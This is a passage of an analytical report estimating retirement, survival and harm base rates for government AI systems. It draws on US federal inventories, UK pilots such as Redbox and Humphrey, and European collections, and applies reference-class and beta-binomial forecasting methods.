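The 314 retired use cases are 8.7% of the 2025 list, a figure that FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* rounds to 9%. This understates the yearly retirement rate, because only use cases from the 2024 list can count as retired and the 2025 list includes many new entries. The rate should use the 2024 list as its denominator.

There are two totals for federal AI use cases in 2024 because four agencies reported late. On 17 December 2024, the day after the deadline, OMB had 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies. On 23 January 2025, its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 from 41 agencies. The late agencies account for the difference of 376: Justice (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases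 in 2025* compared 2025 with the earlier total and reported growth of 105%, but growth from the full total was 69%.

The 314 retirements are 17.9% of the early total and 14.7% of the full total. The lower figure is the better estimate because Justice and the other agencies added later could also retire systems.

### What became of each stage in a year

A single rate hides large differences between planned projects and systems that staff use every day. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, followed individual use cases from one year to the next, although each year's inventory overwrites the last. The public file for 2024 has no identifiers, so they matched entries by title, scored the remaining ones on how similar their titles, descriptions and offices were, and checked the most likely pairs by hand. This linked 1,332 use cases.

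| Stage in 2024 | Linked use cases | Deployed in 2025 | Pilot | Pre-deployment | Retired | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 14% | 9% | 50% | 24% | 4% |
| Pilot | 171 | 30% | 36% | 12% | 17% | 5% |
| Deployed | 584 | 77% | 1% | 3% | 14% | 6% |

Agencies retired 237 of these 1,298 use cases, or 18%. The rate was 14% for deployed systems (95% interval about 11% to 17%). For pilots the interval was 12% to 23%, so it is not clear that they close more often than deployed systems. Projects still in development clearly close more often than deployed systems. More than half of the retirements (128 of 237) were of use cases that had not reached a trial, according to the previous year's list.

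In that year, 51 American pilots went into use and 29 closed, a success rate of 64% among pilots that did either. That is better than the Dutch auditors found for systems that learn from data, where at most 46% of those past the trial stage were still in use. The American figure is uncertain because the 2024 list had no stage called "pilot". Das and colleagues used "Implementation and Assessment" instead, which probably covers some systems already on their way into service.

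Agencies also report retirements inconsistently. Of 26 linked use cases that agencies marked as retired in 2024, they marked 21 as retired again in 2025, although a retirement needs to be reported only once, and listed three as running. Excluding the 21 repeats, agencies reported retiring 293 of about 2,107 use cases that could have closed, or 14%.

### The 801 that could not be traced

All these rates are uncertain because 801 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 had no match in 2025. If every untraced use case that isn't in the retired list continued under a new name, the yearly rate is 14%. If all 801 ended, it is 49%. The true rate is probably much nearer 14%. Das and colleagues warn that agencies rename, merge and split use cases. OMB also let agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively in 2025, and many entries will have moved to a separate file as a result.

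Some use cases certainly did end, however. The US Agency for International Development listed 137 in 2024. The government closed the agency in mid-2025 and moved its remaining work to the State Department, whose own list grew only from 51 to 60. Most of the 137 have therefore probably ended, with no staff left to record them as retired. Counting about 130 of them as retired would raise the yearly rate from 14% to 20%.

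A reasonable range for the retirement rate across all stages is thus 14% to 20% a year. This is based on a single year, and how many systems last several years depends on whether the rate holds.

### Veterans Affairs retired almost a third

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired AI use cases at more than twice the rate of the other agencies combined. It marked 72 use cases as retired, out of 227 it had listed the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). OMB's page and MeriTalk give 229 for the earlier year, but the rate is about 31% either way. The other agencies together retired 242 of 1,904, or 13%.

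The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired a third of its AI projects, but the number of systems it had in operation rose from 130 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, and it had another 136 in development. One retired project, MARS, was meant to sort IT trouble tickets by whether they put patients at risk, and in 2024 the department had described it as only "initiated". The department seems mostly to have cleared out old plans while adding new ones, so a forecaster would be wrong to read the retirements as a collapse in its use of AI.

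The department's inventory gives no reasons for the 72 discontinued use cases. The department told Air Force Times that it discontinues any use case it cannot bring into compliance with the rules, but it has not said how many of the 72 it discontinued for that reason.

VA accounted for 11% of the use cases on the 2024 list and 23% of the retirements, so one department's clean-up can move the national rate by two percentage points. The intervals above are too narrow because they treat use cases as independent, when an office may close thirty at once.

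### When the rules change, the numbers change

NASA listed 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI but had started to include research and development projects that it used to leave out. The reverse had happened earlier, when NASA's count fell from 390 in fiscal year 2022 to 33 in 2023, according to Government Accountability Office reports. NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 use cases added across the government in 2025. Excluding NASA, the list grew by 51% instead of 69%.

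The most widely used AI tools are no longer on the main list. In the separate file for commercial products, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told an industry summit that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. These tools have no individual entries, so nobody can count how many agencies later drop them, and the retirement rate covers only systems that agencies build or buy for a particular job.

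Real growth is easier to see in generative AI, where use cases at the 11 agencies GAO compared rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

### Homeland Security's summer update

Agencies may revise their AI inventories during the year, as the Department of Homeland Security did in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had retired four use cases since January. One was Hurricane Score, which the immigration enforcement agency had used since February 2019 to rate people with pending immigration cases, on a scale of one to five, by how likely they seemed to abscond. Another was a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that had gone live only that January.

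The department gave no reason for dropping Hurricane Score. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped officials as intended. Public information about the tool had already shrunk. Das and colleagues found that its 2024 entry listed bias and false positives as sources of error and described a way to contest the outcome. A year later, the entry listed only false positives and described appeals as ruled out by law. Under the coding rules used here, the system counts as abandoned after seven years, with harm uninvestigated.

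The update also shows a system being retired quietly. The department deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant that had sorted travellers' questions for airport security staff since December 2024. Adoption can also go unrecorded. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, but the public list did not show it as deployed until the update thirteen months later.

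A deadline drove much of this activity. OMB had told agencies to put safeguards on "high-impact" AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. High-impact systems are the main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. Some agencies reclassified systems rather than closing them. Homeland Security downgraded an identity app for travellers and erased the safeguards it had previously described. In the 2025 lists, agencies had already moved 44 of 272 rights- or safety-related systems out of the top category, most of them without a specific reason.

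### Britain closed its own assistants

In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for officials built by its in-house Incubator for AI. By spring 2026 the government had closed four such tools: Redbox, which summarised documents and drafted briefings; Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debate; Caddy, which helped advisers at the charity Citizens Advice; and Medguard, which supported pharmacists.

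Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, explained the closures in a letter to a parliamentary committee dated 1 April 2026 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026). According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), he said the pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient, but several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". He also said the government wanted its specialists to work on housing, education and replacing old systems.

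Development continues on tools such as Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations, and Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records. Both do work specific to government, whereas Redbox did roughly what any commercial chatbot now does. This difference may explain why Redbox was retired, but it explains the retirement of Caddy and Medguard less well, because they were specialised too. Calculating a retirement rate would require a full count of the tools the team had built.

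Official enthusiasm was a poor guide to which tools would last. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, part of its digital roadmap, describes five pilots in November 2025 of tools like Parlex that could save thousands of hours. The minister's letter came about five months later. Thousands of officials used Redbox at its peak, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, but the team retired its code in December 2025.

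The Department for Business and Trade had been adapting its own copy of Redbox for two years, for staff who handle sensitive material. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that this version had changed so much from the original that the department renamed it and kept it running. As with GOV.UK Verify, a forecast that the product would survive would have been wrong, even though its function continued.

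Some government AI systems close because better commercial products appear, which happened less often in the earlier waves. A tax website, for example, had no commercial competitor. An agency that builds a general writing or search assistant competes with companies that release a stronger model every few months, and it may be right to give up. Its staff still have the same function through a commercial product, but the inventory counts the agency's system as retired.

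### Lessons from the AI Exemplars

Britain also ran a wider programme of trials in public services, the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars. The Government Digital Service reported in *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (June 2026) that departments could pilot AI well but found it slow and expensive to go further. Teams kept meeting the same obstacles: they could not show value early, procurement rules got in the way, and their data was not ready. Several departments were duplicating each other's work without gaining from it.

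The government will now back a smaller number of large projects, such as a national AI tutoring programme. This may well end the duplication, but it goes against the cost data from earlier IT projects, where a few very large overruns accounted for most of the excess cost and each extra year of planned duration added risk.

GDS reported successes, including more than 150,000 probation meetings summarised by AI tools and millions of scans supported by a hospital fund. But it did not say how many Exemplars got past the pilot stage, so its review can't be used to calculate a base rate. Its account of the obstacles is more credible than its account of the successes, because an organisation has little reason to invent difficulties in its own programme.

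### Europe has about as many pilots as working systems

The European Commission's Tech Watch collection held 1,295 AI cases by mid-2024. Brizuela and colleagues classed 42% as pilots and 40% as implemented, or roughly one working system for each pilot. Blockchain projects in the same collection had one working system for every four pilots. Little had changed by the time of the OECD's later count, in which most AI cases had still not got past the pilot stage.

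American agencies reported more than two deployed systems for each pilot, but more projects in development than either. Most of this difference probably comes from how the lists are made. American agencies have to report a project when they start to develop or buy it. Tech Watch learns of a project when somebody publicises it, often at the trial stage, and may never hear that the trial has ended.

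Because Tech Watch rechecks old entries only from time to time, its figures don't give a retirement rate for Europe.

### Auditors keep finding missing information

In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that doctors' and nurses' use of generative AI could put patients at risk. According to Nextgov/FCW, the inspector general found that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve such risks. A spokesman replied that clinicians use AI only as a support and that staff make all decisions about care. But staff control over decisions doesn't remove the risk, because if an AI summary leaves out an allergy, the doctor will not know that anything is missing, and without a reporting system nobody will notice that it happens repeatedly.

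In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that Dutch government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems.

American records of AI safeguards are mostly blank. Of the 445 high-impact systems that AI Analytics counts, 16 have an established appeals process, and agencies left that question unanswered for 317. A missing answer does not prove that no process exists, and some of the 445 are still in development and did not have to answer. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed systems and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. Das and colleagues found operator training in place for fewer than one in five.

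The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee had asked the government to improve how it buys AI and funds the replacement of old systems. In May 2026 the responsible department sent the committee new dates. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) reports that most of the deadlines had moved from early 2026 to the autumn or later. Governments are missing deadlines for supervising AI, as they did for putting services online.

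A low count of documented harm from current systems is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Three trials of staff assistants

Staff assistants have been through more measured trials than any other kind of system. The three largest British trials were all of Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024, and their conclusions differed.

The Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 officials for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. Across all 20,000, that would equal the working time of about 1,170 people. But the officials estimated the savings themselves, and the trial had no comparison group.

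The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by surveying staff with and without licences and adjusting for differences between them. Its estimate of 19 minutes a day was about a quarter lower, but still relied on what people remembered about their own work.

The Department for Business and Trade gave staff 1,000 Copilot licences and observed some staff doing set tasks with and without the tool. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without it, although users' own diaries had recorded time saved on this kind of work. The evaluation found no solid evidence that saved time had made the department more productive. However, measuring productivity was not its main aim, and only a small group did the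 observed tasks, so the results do not rule out an effect.

The diaries matter most to forecasters, because nearly every published saving from government AI rests on the same kind of self-report. Forecasters can rely on the surveys to predict whether an assistant will be popular, but they have almost no evidence on whether it will cut a department's costs, and should expect much smaller savings than the announced time savings imply.

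All three trials used models that are now two years old. Current models are far better at spreadsheets and long documents, so the savings on single tasks have probably grown. Turning saved minutes into more casework or a smaller budget depends on managers, and a better model helps less with that.

### Errors by current tools

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 the news site The Markup tested it and found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

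Journalists took five months to expose the fault, and the city took another 22 to decide to close the chatbot. A forecast that the scandal would end it within a year would have been wrong, as it would have been for Chicago's list of likely shooters. Nobody is known to have checked whether the chatbot's advice led a worker to lose tips or a tenant to lose a flat.

A safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in November 2025, partly on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable at first denied that AI was involved, then admitted in January 2026 that the fictitious match came from Microsoft Copilot, and retired within days. The report contained several other mistakes, and the committee might have made the same decision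 without this one.

Contractors also bring AI errors into government. The consultancy Deloitte wrote an A$440,000 report for Australia's employment department about the software that penalises jobseekers. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from the 2019 court case over Robodebt. After a university researcher pointed this out, Deloitte disclosed its use of generative AI and repaid part of its fee.

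Outsiders caught these three errors within months because anyone could question the chatbot or look up a football result. The faults in Robodebt and Horizon took years to establish because few people could see each output. A debt notice reaches one person, and a summary of a probation meeting goes into a file that few people will compare with what was said. If one in a hundred of the 150,000 probation summaries contained a serious mistake, that would be 1,500 summaries, and each mistake would come to light only if the officer or the offender happened to notice it.

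## Choosing a reference class for AI and calculating the base rate

The European Commission's collection of blockchain projects lists 17% as implemented. Among American AI pilots that either went into use or closed in 2025, nearly two-thirds went into use. Either number could serve as the base rate for a new AI pilot, so the choice of reference class matters more than any later calculation.

### What AI shares with the earlier waves

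The main argument for blockchain as the closest match is that innovation teams ran many of the trials, often before anyone had a task that needed the technology. AI has had a similar start in Britain. GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) describes how a central team, the Incubator for AI, built 22 prototypes in twelve months, 11 of which had reached alpha or beta (early test versions). Ten months later GDS conceded that moving beyond pilots was slow and that departments had duplicated one another's work.

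Government agencies have a clearer need for AI than they had for blockchain. Land registries did not lack the trust that a blockchain was meant to provide, but agencies do have a great deal of reading and writing to get through. British central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, and the Incubator for AI estimates in *Building better government* that analysing them by hand takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. The estimate comes from the team that built a tool for the job, but the volume of answers is real. An official can also benefit from a drafting tool immediately, whereas a shared ledger is useless to the first organisation that joins.

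E-government fits better where AI takes over work that agencies already do. Extract, the tool for planning records, is an example. According to the Incubator's *Insights*, an evaluation with more than 30 planning authorities found that it could halve the time to create a record, though staff still had to check and correct the results. By June 2026 every planning authority in England could use it. The public is also taking up AI without waiting for government. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 66% of American adults under 30 had used an AI chatbot, against 23% of those aged 65 and over.

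If AI follows the pattern of e-government, agencies should expect many failed projects, eventual wide use and modest measured gains. British public service productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, the period in which most services went online. This is weak evidence about the effect of any single system, because many other things affect productivity.

This comparison has two problems. First, a web form treats the same entry the same way every time, while a chatbot can invent a rule, as New York's did. Second, staff mostly use generative AI for office work, and the e-government record offers little evidence about tasks such as writing emails. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, more than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it, and direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession.

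The record of predictive systems, including the court cases and the harm, applies directly to AI risk scoring, because risk scoring is the same activity as in the big-data wave and sometimes uses the same software. But most AI use involves no scoring. In Britain, 55% of surveyed workers had used generative AI and 25% had used systems that support decisions. Official lists can give the opposite impression. Only 73 of the 433 systems that Dutch auditors counted in 2024 were generative.

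### What has no precedent

Central programmes brought in most e-government, blockchain and predictive systems. Generative AI often reached the office before the employer had decided anything. Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public workers in March 2025:

| Region | Workers who had used generative AI | Workers who said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |
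| United States | 70% | 32% |
| EU (seven countries) | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

The British figure was 22% in 2023. These levels are probably too high for public workers in general, because the team recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and did not weight the answers. The sampling is a weaker explanation for the gap between the columns, because the same people answered both questions, although some may not have known what their employer had adopted.

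Staff who adopt a tool without being asked can also keep using AI after an official project ends. If a department closes its own assistant, they may go back to a consumer chatbot, and that use won't appear in any inventory. Use can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Eleven percent of respondents had used some kind of AI at work and stopped, about one in seven of those who had ever used it.

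AI also arrives inside software that agencies already buy. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, reports that Britain's tax authority began with 32,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot and planned to have 50,000 in 2026. Such a product has no separate project that can succeed or fail. Its use ends if the agency does not renew the licences or the supplier changes the package, so the record of government IT projects is a poor guide to how long it will last.

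Finally, the technology improves within months, and good tools close because better ones appear. Redbox closed for this reason in 2025, after more than 6,000 users had sent it 1.3 million messages. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Air Force launched its chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024 and shut it down on 31 December 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that GenAI.mil, a system for the whole Defense Department, replaced it. Staff still had a chatbot after both Redbox and NIPRGPT closed.

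Some tools closed because of bad data rather than obsolescence, including Hackney's child-abuse model and Medguard, one of the tools that a British minister reported closed in April 2026. The Incubator's *Building better frontline services* explains that the Medguard team had hoped to build an assistant for pharmacists, but the available data made this unworkable, so it published a study instead. In 277 cases, the AI found every known prescribing problem, but it raised false alarms for 17% of patients and got both the problems and the remedies fully right in fewer than half of the cases.

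### Objections to reference classes for AI

Most published arguments about reference classes for AI concern the much larger question of when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) treats each year since 1956, when the field began, as a trial that might have produced AGI. To estimate the chance of success in a single trial, it draws on classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

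A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and no clear connection with later ones, and called the method "useless". Another replied that the results depend mostly on the reference classes, which is fair but moves the dispute to the choice of class. Critics of the outside view in general argue that people pick whichever class gives the answer they want and then dismiss disagreement as bias. They also argue that a truly new technology may differ from every member of the class more than the members differ from one another.

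These objections are strong for AGI, which had never happened when Davidson wrote, but weaker for whether an agency will keep a piece of software. Agencies have kept or dropped thousands of systems, a year between two inventories is a clear trial, and the causes have mostly stayed the same. The obstacles that British teams reported in 2026, such as procurement rules and unready data, would have been familiar in 2003. The earlier waves are much less useful for predicting how well an AI system will do its work, because that depends on models that did not exist then.

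A reference class should be as narrow as possible while still giving a base rate the forecaster trusts. This rule comes from a prompt in *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI models forecast. For evidence in court, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes borrowing statisticians' methods for choosing between models. Under these methods, a narrower class has to predict well enough to make up for having fewer cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't settle it for a single case. A forecaster assessing one chatbot therefore still has to use judgement.

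### Let the class follow the use

"AI" is a poor reference class because it covers both a filter for tax returns and a tool for writing emails, and because agencies change what they list under it, as NASA did when it went from 18 use cases to 425 in a year. Grouping systems by use works better because use determines who notices an error, who pays and what happens if the system is wrong. The same product can then belong to two classes. For example, a general chatbot becomes a risk-scoring system when an official pastes in ten benefit claims and asks which look suspicious.

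| Use | Class for how long it lasts | Class for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant bought with office software | None of the waves; licence renewals | No counted class |
| Staff assistant that the agency builds | Government-built assistants and other deployed AI | No counted class |
| Chatbot for the public | Government websites and deployed AI | No counted class |
| Document processing | Deployed AI | No counted class |
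| Risk scoring | Predictive systems | Systems that affect people's entitlements |
| Agents that act on cases | AI pilots, with a wide range | Automated decisions such as Robodebt and MiDAS |

The blockchain record is still useful as the reference class for a prototype that a central team has built but no department has agreed to run, whatever the prototype does. Once an office adopts the tool and pays for it, the forecaster should switch to the row that matches what the tool is used for.

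### From a yearly rate to several years

An inventory gives the share of systems retired in one year. If that rate r stays the same, the share still running after t years is:

(1 − r)^t

At 15% a year, 0.85³ or about 61% survive three years. Four rates from the record show how quickly small differences grow:

| Yearly rate | Source | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | British councils' fraud scoring | 70% | 56% |
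| 14% | American AI systems already deployed | 64% | 47% |
| 20% | American use cases at all stages, upper estimate | 51% | 33% |
| 32% | Department of Veterans Affairs | 31% | 15% |

An agency can clear out its old plans only once, so it would be wrong to conclude from the last row that 85% of its working systems will be gone in five years. Government-wide rates may include a similar one-off effect from the April 2026 deadline for high-impact systems.

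Even without such events, a constant closure rate is doubtful, because the weakest systems close first. Suppose half of an agency's systems each have a 25% chance of closing in any year, and the other half have a 5% chance. In the first year, 15% close. After five years, 51% are left, compared with 44% if the rate had stayed at 15%. The yearly rate has dropped to about 10%, because most of the remaining systems are from the group with the 5% chance. When systems differ in this way, assuming that the first-year rate stays constant underestimates long-run survival.

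Contract renewals and better products lower the survival rate. A system may be safe for three years and then be replaced by a cheaper commercial product when its contract comes up for renewal. Only a second and third year of matched American inventories can show which effect is stronger. Until then, a reasonable estimate is that about half of deployed AI systems survive five years, slightly above the 47% in the table.

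### Adding a few new cases to a class rate

Old classes are large and only partly relevant, while the relevant cases are few. The beta-binomial method combines them by treating the class rate as if it came from a small imaginary sample. The name comes from the two distributions involved, a beta distribution for the unknown rate and a binomial one for the number of successes. The calculation is simple:

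updated rate = (class rate × weight + new successes) ÷ (weight + new cases)

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a prototype from a central innovation team will carry on. The reference class is the blockchain projects in the European Commission's collection, which have a base rate of 17%, and the forecaster gives this rate the weight of ten cases. The new evidence is the six British tools in the minister's account of April 2026, of which two (Consult and Extract) carried on and four closed. The updated estimate is (0.17 × 10 + 2) ÷ (10 + 6) = 3.7 ÷ 16, or about 23%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 46%.

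Flyvbjerg describes reference class forecasting as pulling the forecaster's best guess towards the class average and widening its interval. The beta-binomial method does this too. The new cases alone give 33%, and the updated rate lies 6/16 of the way from 17% to 33%. This matches Kahneman and Tversky's formula with r = 0.375.

The weight is a judgement about how similar the reference class is to AI, not a count of its cases. The European collection held 270 blockchain cases, but a weight of 270 would keep the estimate near 17% whatever happened to the six AI tools, which is unreasonable when blockchain is a different technology. A weight of two gives an estimate of 29%, and a weight of 50 gives 19%.

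Davidson handles the same choice with what he calls virtual successes. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the chance of success starts at 1 in 100, and 100 failures follow. With one virtual success the chance falls to 1 in 200, but with ten it falls only to 1 in 110.

Some evidence suggests that combining sources improves forecasts. Bordley (2014), in *Reference Class Forecasting*, started with a reference class to estimate an employee fund's healthcare costs and then updated the estimate with a statistical model. The combined forecast had a lower error than either source alone. This was one application, so it shows only that the method can help.

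The six British tools need a closer look, though, because they came to notice through an announcement about closures. The Incubator lists Caddy, one of the four, as live, with more than 40 Citizens Advice offices using it and over 70 on a waiting list. That page apparently postdates the announcement, since it calls Keir Starmer the former prime minister. The minister may have meant only that government would stop developing Caddy. If Caddy survived, the updated rate is 4.7 ÷ 16, or 29%.

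A fuller count starts from the 22 prototypes. By mid-2026 the Incubator described Caddy, the legal search tool Lex and the note-taking tool Minute as live, and Extract was available across England. If all four were among the 22, which is uncertain, 18% of the prototypes reached this stage, and adding them to the blockchain class leaves the estimate at 18%. About 20% is a reasonable base rate for such prototypes.

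### When two classes both fit

Sometimes a system belongs about equally to two classes. The simplest answer is a weighted average:

rate = w × (rate in class A) + (1 − w) × (rate in class B)

Suppose a central team has built a document tool and a department is already testing it. Blockchain pilots suggest a 17% chance of regular use, and American AI pilots suggest 64%. Weighting the two equally gives an estimate of about 40%.

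Equal weights are only a starting point, and can be adjusted by how well each class predicts the outcomes of similar projects. Davidson adjusts the weights on his rival models in this way. If the true rate is 17%, as in the blockchain class, the chance that exactly two of six tools survive is about 21%. If it is 64%, the chance is about 10%. Two survivors therefore favour the blockchain class by two to one, which raises its weight from 50% to 67% and lowers the estimate to 33%.

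Counting Caddy as a survivor reverses this. Three survivors out of six are about four times as likely at a survival rate of 64% as at 17%, and the estimate rises to 55%. This overstates the effect of Caddy's status, because it treats both class rates as exactly known. If each rate is given the weight of only ten cases, the estimate is 35% if Caddy did not survive and 51% if it did. That is still a large difference for one tool to make, so it is worth telephoning Citizens Advice to check Caddy's status before calculating further.

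A weighted average can also hide what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who gets 40% by averaging classes with base rates of 17% and 64% thinks the tool probably belongs to one class or the other. It then makes sense to look for evidence of which one, such as whether the department has put the tool in next year's budget.

### Correcting for cases that never reach the record

Every reference class above is missing some cases. A rough correction is to guess how much more often one outcome is recorded than the other, multiply the under-recorded cases by that factor, and recalculate the share. If blockchain successes are twice as likely as failures to be recorded in the European collection, the 83 failures in every 100 recorded cases should be counted as 166. The share in use is then 17 in 183, or 9%.

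| Figure | As recorded | Assumed bias | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain pilots that reached regular use | 17% | Successes recorded twice as often | 9% |
| American AI pilots that went into use | 64% | Successes recorded twice as often | 47% |
| Deployed American AI systems retired in a year | 14% | Surviving systems traced 1.5 times as often | 20% |
| E-government projects that failed totally (Heeks) | 35% | Failures noticed twice as often | 21% |

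The correction factors are guesses, but two of the results agree with better evidence. The corrected American pilot rate of 47% is close to the Dutch audit's 46% ceiling, and that audit covered all 70 organisations it approached. Heeks's corrected rate is close to the one in five software projects that Standish counted as cancelled. This agreement may be luck, so it supports the direction of the corrections more than their size.

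Bias in the American inventories changes from year to year. Brookings found that 21 agencies reported in 2023, none of them small, and 41 in 2025, 11 of them small. The Defense Department doesn't take part, so NIPRGPT appears in none of the lists. The harm rate of about 1% needs no further correction, since it already assumes that half of the serious harms are unknown.

### Base rates by use and outcome

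The table below gives the starting probabilities. Each range should contain the true rate about four times in five. Grade B means the figure is based on a count of at least 80 comparable cases, though the count has known gaps. Grade C means the cases are few or the class fits loosely, and grade D means the figure is mostly judgement. Grade A would require a complete list of similar systems tracked for five years, and no such list exists.

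Of the three known assistants that agencies built themselves, Redbox and NIPRGPT have closed, and the British trade department's DBT Assist is still running. Combining these cases with the 50% rate for deployed AI, weighted as four cases, gives 43%. The table has 35% because DBT Assist has not yet run for five years and commercial products keep improving. Public chatbots face less competition from commercial products, so their figure is only slightly below 50%. Tax scoring and record matching have lasted for decades in the United States and Britain, but only the surviving systems are well known, so 80% is a more prudent estimate than 95%.

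The 7% figure for national payment systems comes from an invented count of 30 such systems, so its D grade is justified. As in the Dutch estimate, "serious harm" means that a system wrongly cost at least 1,000 people money or benefits at some point in its life.

The five-year rates start when a system enters regular use. For a system still on trial, the forecaster has to multiply the rate by the chance that the system reaches regular use. A document-processing pilot has about a 50% chance of reaching regular use and then a 50% chance of lasting five years, or 25% overall. A central team's prototype for the same work has a 20% chance of reaching regular use and the same 50% chance of lasting, or 10% overall.

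| Use | Outcome | Base rate | Range | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype from a central innovation team | Reaches regular use | 20% | 10–40% | C |
| Pilot run by the agency that would use it | Reaches regular use | 50% | 35–65% | B |
| Staff assistant bought with office software | Agency still pays for some AI assistant after five years | 90% | 75–97% | D |
| General staff assistant built by the agency | Same product in use after five years | 35% | 10–60% | C |
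| Chatbot for the public | Same product in use after five years | 45% | 25–60% | C |
| Document processing | Same product in use after five years | 50% | 33–60% | B |
| Risk scoring of benefit claims by local bodies | Still in use after five years | 55% | 35–65% | B |
| National tax scoring or record matching | Still in use after five years | 80% | 60–95% | C |
| Agents that act on cases | Same product in use after five years | 40% | 15–65% | D |
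| Staff assistants, chatbots and document processing | Serious harm | Below 1% | 0–3% | D |
| Typical system that affects entitlements | Serious harm | 1% | 0.2–6% | C |
| National system or agent that can stop payments or raise debts | Serious harm | 7% | 2–25% | D |
| Any new system built to order | Launches by the announced date | 30% | 20–45% | C |
| Any new system built to order | Costs more than twice its budget | 11% | 8–18% | B |

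## Warning signs and how much each should move a forecast

The base rates for AI describe an average system of each kind. A forecaster can adjust the rate for a particular system using warning signs. These are features that outsiders can see before or soon after launch and that are more common among systems that later fail or do harm.

Warning signs of abandonment and of harm need separate lists, because a senior manager and secure funding make a system less likely to be abandoned but may keep a harmful one running longer.

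### Likelihood ratios

The strength of a sign depends on how much more often it occurs among failures than among successes. Suppose a sign occurs in 80% of failures and 50% of successes. Dividing the first share by the second gives 1.6, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. To apply it to a system with a 30% chance of failure:

1. Turn the probability into odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43.
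2. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio: 0.43 × 1.6 = 0.69.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.69 ÷ 1.69 = 41%.

If a warning sign appears in four out of five failures but also in half of successes, seeing it raises the forecast chance of failure by only 11 percentage points, from 30% to about 41%. The absence of the sign is also evidence. It is missing in 20% of failures and 50% of successes, a ratio of 0.4, so its absence lowers the chance of failure from 30% to about 15%.

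### Lists of causes drawn from failures alone

Most published lists of warning signs give the share of failed projects that had each sign, but not the share of successful projects that did. Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021), in *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, reviewed 64 studies, extracted 18 causes of failure and traced them to 181 root causes. Poor work on requirements had the most root causes (22), followed by poor project management (19) and missing features (16). They suggest that the causes with the most root causes need the most attention. But these numbers count the different explanations in the literature, not the projects that had each problem. The review also has no matching count for successful projects, so it can't show whether they handled requirements any better.

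The US GAO's *Critical Factors Underlying Successful Major Acquisitions* (2011) has the opposite weakness because it covers only purchases that officials considered successful. It lists nine factors, each critical to at least three of the seven purchases, but failed purchases may have had many of the same factors.

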